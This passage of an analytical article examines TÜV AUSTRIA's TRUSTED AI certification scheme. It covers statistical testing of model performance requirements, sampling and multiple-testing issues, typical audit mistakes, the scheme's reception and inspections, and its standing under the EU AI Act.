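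That position paper is stricter about test data than the 2021 catalog. It calls the term "sufficiently representative" meaningless unless the test cases are drawn at random from a well-defined distribution after training is complete. It also rejects fixed test sets for certification, because information about them could always leak into training. The 2021 field test already required new data, but the data didn't have to be a random sample.

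The position paper is more lenient about training data. It calls rules that directly restrict how developers build their training set "at best futile", because developers may have good reasons to add many difficult or artificial cases. Yet the 2021 catalog contains such a rule, which requires every part of the data split to be representative. The position paper has the better argument, because an unrepresentative training set does no harm if the finished model passes a valid test.

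### Defining the domain and drawing the sample

Schweighofer and colleagues ask for a written definition of how and where people will use the system, what technical conditions its inputs must meet, and how to draw independent test cases. For the scratch detector, this means extending the scope agreed at the kick-off meeting with a rule for picking test parts from production.

The sampling plan can change the result a lot. Suppose that 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and the detector is right on 85% of the blue parts but only 5% of the red ones. In a simple random sample, the expected accuracy is

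0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 5% = 69%

If the sample contains equally many parts of each color, it is

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% = 45%

Both figures are correct. The 69% is the chance that the detector judges the next part from the production line correctly, while the 45% gives both colors the same weight. A certificate that gives only one of them, without the sampling plan, is of little use. Readers can't tell from either figure that the detector fails on almost every red part, so red parts need their own MPR if they matter.

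### Setting the requirements by risk

In conventional engineering, risk analysis often takes a component's probability of failure as given. Under the position paper's proposal for machine learning, the developer instead decides how likely each harmful error is allowed to be, and that limit becomes the MPR.

For example, suppose a clinic screens 100,000 people a year, of whom 1,000 are ill, and a later examination can catch at most 100 missed cases. The model then needs a recall of at least 90%. Statistics can't determine the limit of 100. Schweighofer and colleagues want developers to derive it from the business case, legal obligations and the residual risk they are willing to accept, though the people exposed to that risk may well prefer a different limit.

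### The statistical test

Let θ be the model's true accuracy over the whole domain. For an MPR of 90%, the hypotheses are

H₀: θ ≤ 0.90  and  H₁: θ > 0.90

The 2025 white paper states the hypotheses with the observed accuracy in place of the true accuracy, θ. This must be a slip, since the true accuracy is uncertain and has to be tested, while no test is needed to see that an observed 94% is more than 90%.

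The model passes if its result would be sufficiently unlikely for a model that is right exactly 90% of the time. With 94 correct answers in 100 cases, the probability of doing at least that well is

p = Σ (from k = 94 to 100) C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.117

This p-value is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the model fails. With 188 correct answers in 200 cases, the observed accuracy is the same, but p falls to 0.032 and the model passes.

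Failing the test doesn't show that the model is bad. A model with a true accuracy of 94% would pass only about 28% of the time with 100 test cases, about 58% with 200, and about 94% with 500. A developer who uses a small test set therefore mostly reduces their own chance of passing, which is a good feature of the method. Under the 2021 wording, a small test set could work in the developer's favor.

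In the patient example, only the 100 ill people in a test of 10,000 count toward recall. If the MPR for recall is 90%, then for the same reason as before, finding 94 of them isn't enough and the model would have to find 96. To get 200 ill patients by drawing at random, the developer needs about 20,000 people. Drawing ill and healthy patients separately, each at random, takes fewer people. The measured recall is then still valid, but the developer has to weight the two groups by their real proportions to calculate accuracy or precision. The position paper allows such shortcuts if the developer can justify them mathematically.

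### Several requirements at once

Most systems have more than one MPR. If a system falls short on ten requirements and the auditors test each at the 5% level, the chance that it passes at least one test by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Schweighofer and colleagues propose the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each of the ten requirements at the 0.5% level keeps the overall chance to at most 5%. But the model with 188 correct answers out of 200 would then fail, because it would need 191.

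The correction makes sense if the auditors report each result as a separate finding. It is needed when a single success is enough for a certificate, as when a developer submits one retrained version after another. But it is needlessly strict if the system must pass all ten tests to get a certificate. A system that misses even one requirement would have to pass that test by luck, and the chance of this is at most 5% even without the correction.

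### Mistakes that the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits, many of which the 2021 paper warned about. Developers normalized data or selected features before splitting the data, so the test data influenced the training. They put images from the same video into both the training and test sets. They reported accuracy without precision and recall, used test sets too small for confident conclusions, or based their statistics on wrong assumptions.

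Other mistakes concern the domain. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although they intended it for all of Europe. Others had no images from certain operating conditions and simulated those conditions with filters, so their systems were neither trained nor tested on real images of them. Developers also misused explanation methods, for example by presenting explanations to users as a sign of how far to trust a prediction.

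The white paper doesn't report how many systems the auditors examined or how often each mistake occurred, so its list can't show how common these problems are in industry. Companies that volunteer for an audit may also be more careful than most. The list does show that the basic checks are worth making, even when developers expect an audit.

### Limits of the method

A test result may not hold once the data change, as with the plant's new lamps. Robustness tests can cover some changes in advance, but according to the position paper, valid measures for them are often very difficult and sometimes impossible to design.

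Showing that failures are rare takes a large test sample. To show at the 5% level that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 independent cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Someone also has to label every case correctly. This is feasible for bottle caps but hardly for rare diseases. The position paper calls the large effort "inevitable" for many applications, although artificial cases can sometimes replace part of the sample.

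The weakest part is probably the definition of the domain, because it is written in words. If it says "photos taken in normal daylight", one engineer may include a December afternoon and another may not, and their samples will differ. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect. They consider a sample representative if it fits the domain as the "average informed user" understands it. This is reasonable, but part of the guarantee then depends on an interpretation that p-values don't account for.

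Test sets can differ enough to change a model's scores even when people try to follow the same instructions. Schweighofer and colleagues cite researchers who built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, according to the original protocol. Leading models did worse on them than on the original test set. An auditor could check for this problem by having two teams independently draw samples from the same written definition. If the model's scores on the two samples differ by more than chance would explain, the definition is too vague to support a certificate.

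## How the paper was received and how the scheme developed

The 2021 white paper opens with statements from two reviewers. Marco Huber of the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation, a German applied research institute, wrote that nobody had yet presented an audit catalog in this form. He liked that it built on existing criteria for software development and addressed ethical issues, but noted that it only covered certain areas, such as supervised learning and applications of low criticality. Bernhard Moser, research director of SCCH, called the paper a "useful starting point" for studying a subject with unresolved issues and found its advice on avoiding pitfalls very helpful.

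Winter and colleagues thank the reviewers for taking part in a "soft-review process". They don't define the term, but it doesn't sound like journal peer review, in which an editor can reject a paper. Moser was also fairly close to the work. The white paper cites two articles that Moser co-wrote on the challenges of using AI in practice, and SCCH joined the project a year later. The statements may still be right, but they are endorsements rather than independent evaluations.

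Huber also reviewed the group's 2023 position paper, *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, and supported its call to test AI systems separately for each application. But Huber worried that the AI Act's strict requirements could hinder innovation, while the paper mainly criticizes the Act for not requiring proper testing. Another, anonymous reviewer is a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. Hochreiter, who co-wrote both papers, was on the ELLIS board in 2021.

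### Outside researchers and the confidential catalog

Gregor Autischer, Kerstin Waxnegger and Dominik Kowald, researchers in Graz, wanted to try AI certification on a real system. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* describes three guides they considered: TÜV AUSTRIA's white paper, the AI Assessment Catalogue from the research organization Fraunhofer, and a white paper by the public audit institutions of several European countries. They concluded that TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme could serve only as a reference point, because its catalog isn't public.

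Instead, they used Fraunhofer's public catalog to assess software that recognizes emotions in the faces of people watching an interactive film. The catalog gave their assessment a clear structure, but they found it cumbersome and time-consuming to use.

Their complaint about access is slightly too strong. Winter and colleagues write that the requirements "will be publicly available", as is usual for standards, and invite readers to request them from TÜV AUSTRIA by email. Only the auditors' part is confidential. But the conclusion still holds, because an outside auditor with only the requirements could look for the same problems as TÜV AUSTRIA but couldn't know what evidence it would accept.

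TÜV AUSTRIA has less reason to keep its statistical tests secret than its document checks. If developers know that the auditors will draw 500 new cases at random and require a certain score, the only honest way to prepare is to build a better model. TÜV AUSTRIA could probably publish its instructions for these tests without making the tests easier to pass, and outside researchers could then check the instructions.

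Waxnegger and Kowald work at Know Center, an Austrian AI research center that has since become a competitor, announcing its own seal for AI applications in August 2026 (APA-OTS, *Pressekonferenz*, 2026). This isn't a good reason to dismiss their criticism, because the announcement came 18 months after the study, the study used Fraunhofer's catalog, and anyone can confirm from the white paper that the auditors' notes are confidential.

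In a second study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the same three researchers, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, cited the 2021 white paper only in passing and again used Fraunhofer's catalog. Nobody maintained the original emotion recognition software anymore, so they rebuilt its model and assessed it on reliability and fairness, two of the catalog's six dimensions. At first they couldn't assess fairness properly because the data had too little information on age, race and other characteristics. After they adapted the data and improved the model, it met the criteria for both dimensions.

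They assessed their own system, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent audit would be. But the study supports one of the TÜV AUSTRIA group's main arguments, because technical tests revealed reliability problems that a review of the documents alone could have missed.

Outsiders seem to have rarely discussed the white paper in detail. The first Graz study covers it in one paragraph, and the second only cites it. Most of the follow-up work comes from the group itself. Even *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, the 2022 white paper from a wider range of institutes and testing companies, shares two authors with the 2021 paper (Doms and Weissenböck).

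### From pilot projects to a joint venture

TÜV AUSTRIA and JKU began the work in 2019. *Artificial intelligence put to the test* (Guthan, 2021), a company news article from the week after the white paper came out, quotes TÜV AUSTRIA's chief executive, Stefan Haas, as saying that the first certification projects were under way, most of them in industry and some in the consumer sector. Haas also said that the partners wanted to certify safety-critical applications next.

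The partners founded TRUSTIFAI in 2023, a year after SCCH joined, to make TÜV AUSTRIA's auditing more widely available. It isn't entirely clear who owns it. A July 2026 press release distributed by APA-OTS describes it as a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA and SCCH, while one from September also names JKU as a partner.

TRUSTIFAI's role raises a question about independence. According to the July release, it helps organizations develop, test, inspect and certify AI systems. TÜV AUSTRIA, one of its owners, issues the certificates. If TRUSTIFAI helped a company build a system that TÜV AUSTRIA then certified, TÜV AUSTRIA would have a financial interest in both jobs. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and the partners may have rules against it. But Schweighofer and colleagues write that an assessment's objectivity depends on the institution's independence, so it would help if the partners published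 such rules.

The research continues in two JKU projects with TÜV AUSTRIA and SCCH. *Zertifizierung von Deep Learning (TÜV III)*, a contract research project that runs from March 2025 to February 2027, works toward certifying AI systems that make critical decisions. *Zertifizierung von Machine Learning Systemen* develops the audit catalog further for safety-critical applications. The EU partly funded the 2021 paper, and the state of Upper Austria and Austrian federal ministries supported the 2023 paper.

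The revised white paper of September 2025 has 14 authors, including five of the original eight. It makes functional trustworthiness the core of the scheme and aligns the catalog with the AI Act. The chapter on functional requirements grew from 12 sections to 13. In pressetext's *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box* of December 2026, TRUSTIFAI still advertised 56 test categories, the same as the number of sections listed in 2021. Either another chapter has lost a section or the figure is out of date.

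In the same press release, TRUSTIFAI stated that the scheme also covers products based on generative AI, and therefore most of the AI systems on the market. This goes well beyond the 2025 white paper, which left for future work foundation models that have no specific intended use. The two statements are compatible if TRUSTIFAI means only products with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one company's tariffs.

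### The claims to be first

On its service page, TÜV AUSTRIA calls TRUSTED AI "the world's first Machine Learning (ML) certification scheme". The public audit institutions had published an audit catalog for machine learning in November 2020, four months before TÜV AUSTRIA published its own. Their catalog guides auditors who examine how public bodies use algorithms and includes a spreadsheet tool, but companies can't be certified under it. Fraunhofer published its catalog in July 2021.

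TÜV AUSTRIA may therefore have been the first to sell a certificate of this kind, although an earlier scheme elsewhere is hard to rule out. Schweighofer and colleagues more cautiously call TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalog "one of the world's first" for trustworthy AI.

In October 2023, the position paper made the narrower claim that the certificate was the first and only one on the market to cover the quality of the finished AI product as well as its development. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published two months later, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI, but a company could meet them and still sell a model that makes too many mistakes.

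But Fraunhofer's catalog also has detailed criteria for assessing the product, covering the technical properties of a particular application. The claim therefore depends on the words "commercially available certificate", and the position paper doesn't compare the certificate with any others to support it.

By late 2025, TÜV Saarland, a separate company from TÜV AUSTRIA, was advertising a seal for AI applications after an independent test (*Geprüfte KI-Anwendung*, 2025). Know Center's seal also involves an independent review of the application against defined criteria. A buyer would need the full criteria for all three schemes to tell which is the strictest, and some of TÜV AUSTRIA's are confidential.

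### Inspections and certificates

Two companies have announced that their systems passed an inspection under the scheme. The first was Global Hydro, whose system uses vibration sensors on the outside of the casing to measure turbine wear. According to the companies' release on APA-OTS, TRUSTIFAI assessed the system's performance, data quality, definition of use and human oversight, among other things. The system only makes recommendations and doesn't control the turbine. It marks uncertain predictions and switches to a fallback mode when input data are missing or faulty.

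The second system is Entropia, made by the Graz company Rabensteiner Engineering. It predicts how much heat the customers of a biomass or district heating plant will need, and combines the forecast with a digital model of the plant to plan its operation. TRUSTIFAI announced the successful inspection on November 28, 2026, in pressetext's *Vertrauenswürdige KI für die Wärmewende*. The inspectors used TÜV AUSTRIA's catalog. Among other things, they checked the performance guarantees and how clearly the developers had separated the AI forecasts from the planning. As with Global Hydro, the AI doesn't perform any safety-critical functions.

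In September 2026, APA-OTS distributed a release that describes the service as a path from a first assessment through gap analysis and technical inspection to certification by TÜV AUSTRIA. Inspectors examine a system and report whether it meets the requirements they checked. Passing the inspection doesn't in itself give the company a three-year certificate or commit it to yearly monitoring audits. The Entropia announcement makes this easy to overlook, because its subtitle describes the result as confirmation that the software is a "Trusted AI" system.

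All the public information about these inspections comes from the companies involved. The Global Hydro release doesn't give an error rate, a minimum performance requirement or the number of test cases, so outsiders can't judge how well the system detects wear. Yet the group's own position paper says the definition of the domain, the performance requirements and the test results should be accessible to all users. Global Hydro's customers may well receive this information, but prospective customers would benefit from it too.

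No holder of the full certificate appears to be publicly known. The partners mentioned "a number of pilot projects" in 2023, "several audits" of systems in production in 2025 and "numerous projects" in 2026, but named no certificate holder. Some companies probably do have one, since Schweighofer and colleagues report findings from several years of certification audits. Holders may not want to advertise it, though this would be a little strange for a seal meant to reassure customers. TÜV AUSTRIA could settle the matter by publishing a register of certificates with their scope and expiry dates, which would also let buyers check a supplier's claim to be certified.

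### Legal standing

An accreditation body can check that a company that wants to issue certificates is competent and impartial. The 2025 scheme doesn't have this kind of accreditation. The 2021 white paper shows that TÜV TRUST IT, a member of the TÜV AUSTRIA group, had official German recognition for IT security services such as penetration testing, but not for certifying AI.

According to Schweighofer and colleagues, a company could even use the catalog to audit itself. They wrote that the accredited schemes available in 2025 mostly covered management practices or single aspects of performance, largely because researchers were still working on the technical questions. They expected their approach to meet the coming European standards. TÜV AUSTRIA was less careful in its advertising, claiming in a November 2025 press release that the scheme makes AI projects "trustworthy, secure and compliant".

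The missing standards matter because the AI Act describes many of its requirements only in general terms. The European Commission asked the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to fill in the details in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Once the EU has published a harmonized standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

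Autischer and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the full set of standards was delayed. On December 3, 2026, TRUSTIFAI said that CEN and CENELEC were still working on them. TRUSTIFAI's experts contribute to this work, which should help keep the catalog close to the final standards. Their involvement doesn't guarantee a match, and even a close match would not give the certificate the legal effect of a harmonized standard.

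Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the standards were late. The postponement would not change the certificate's legal standing. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the Act lets providers do the required assessment themselves. A voluntary audit can add an outside check in these cases, but the provider remains responsible for complying with the Act.

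Until the standards are ready, a certificate is about as reliable as the audit behind it. It can give a buyer good evidence that outside experts examined the data, the development process and the model's performance for a particular use. Certification can also help a provider find mistakes early and prepare documents that the AI Act will require anyway. But a certificate doesn't establish that a high-risk system is legal, and a buyer should ask the supplier for its exact scope, the performance requirements and the test results before relying on it.
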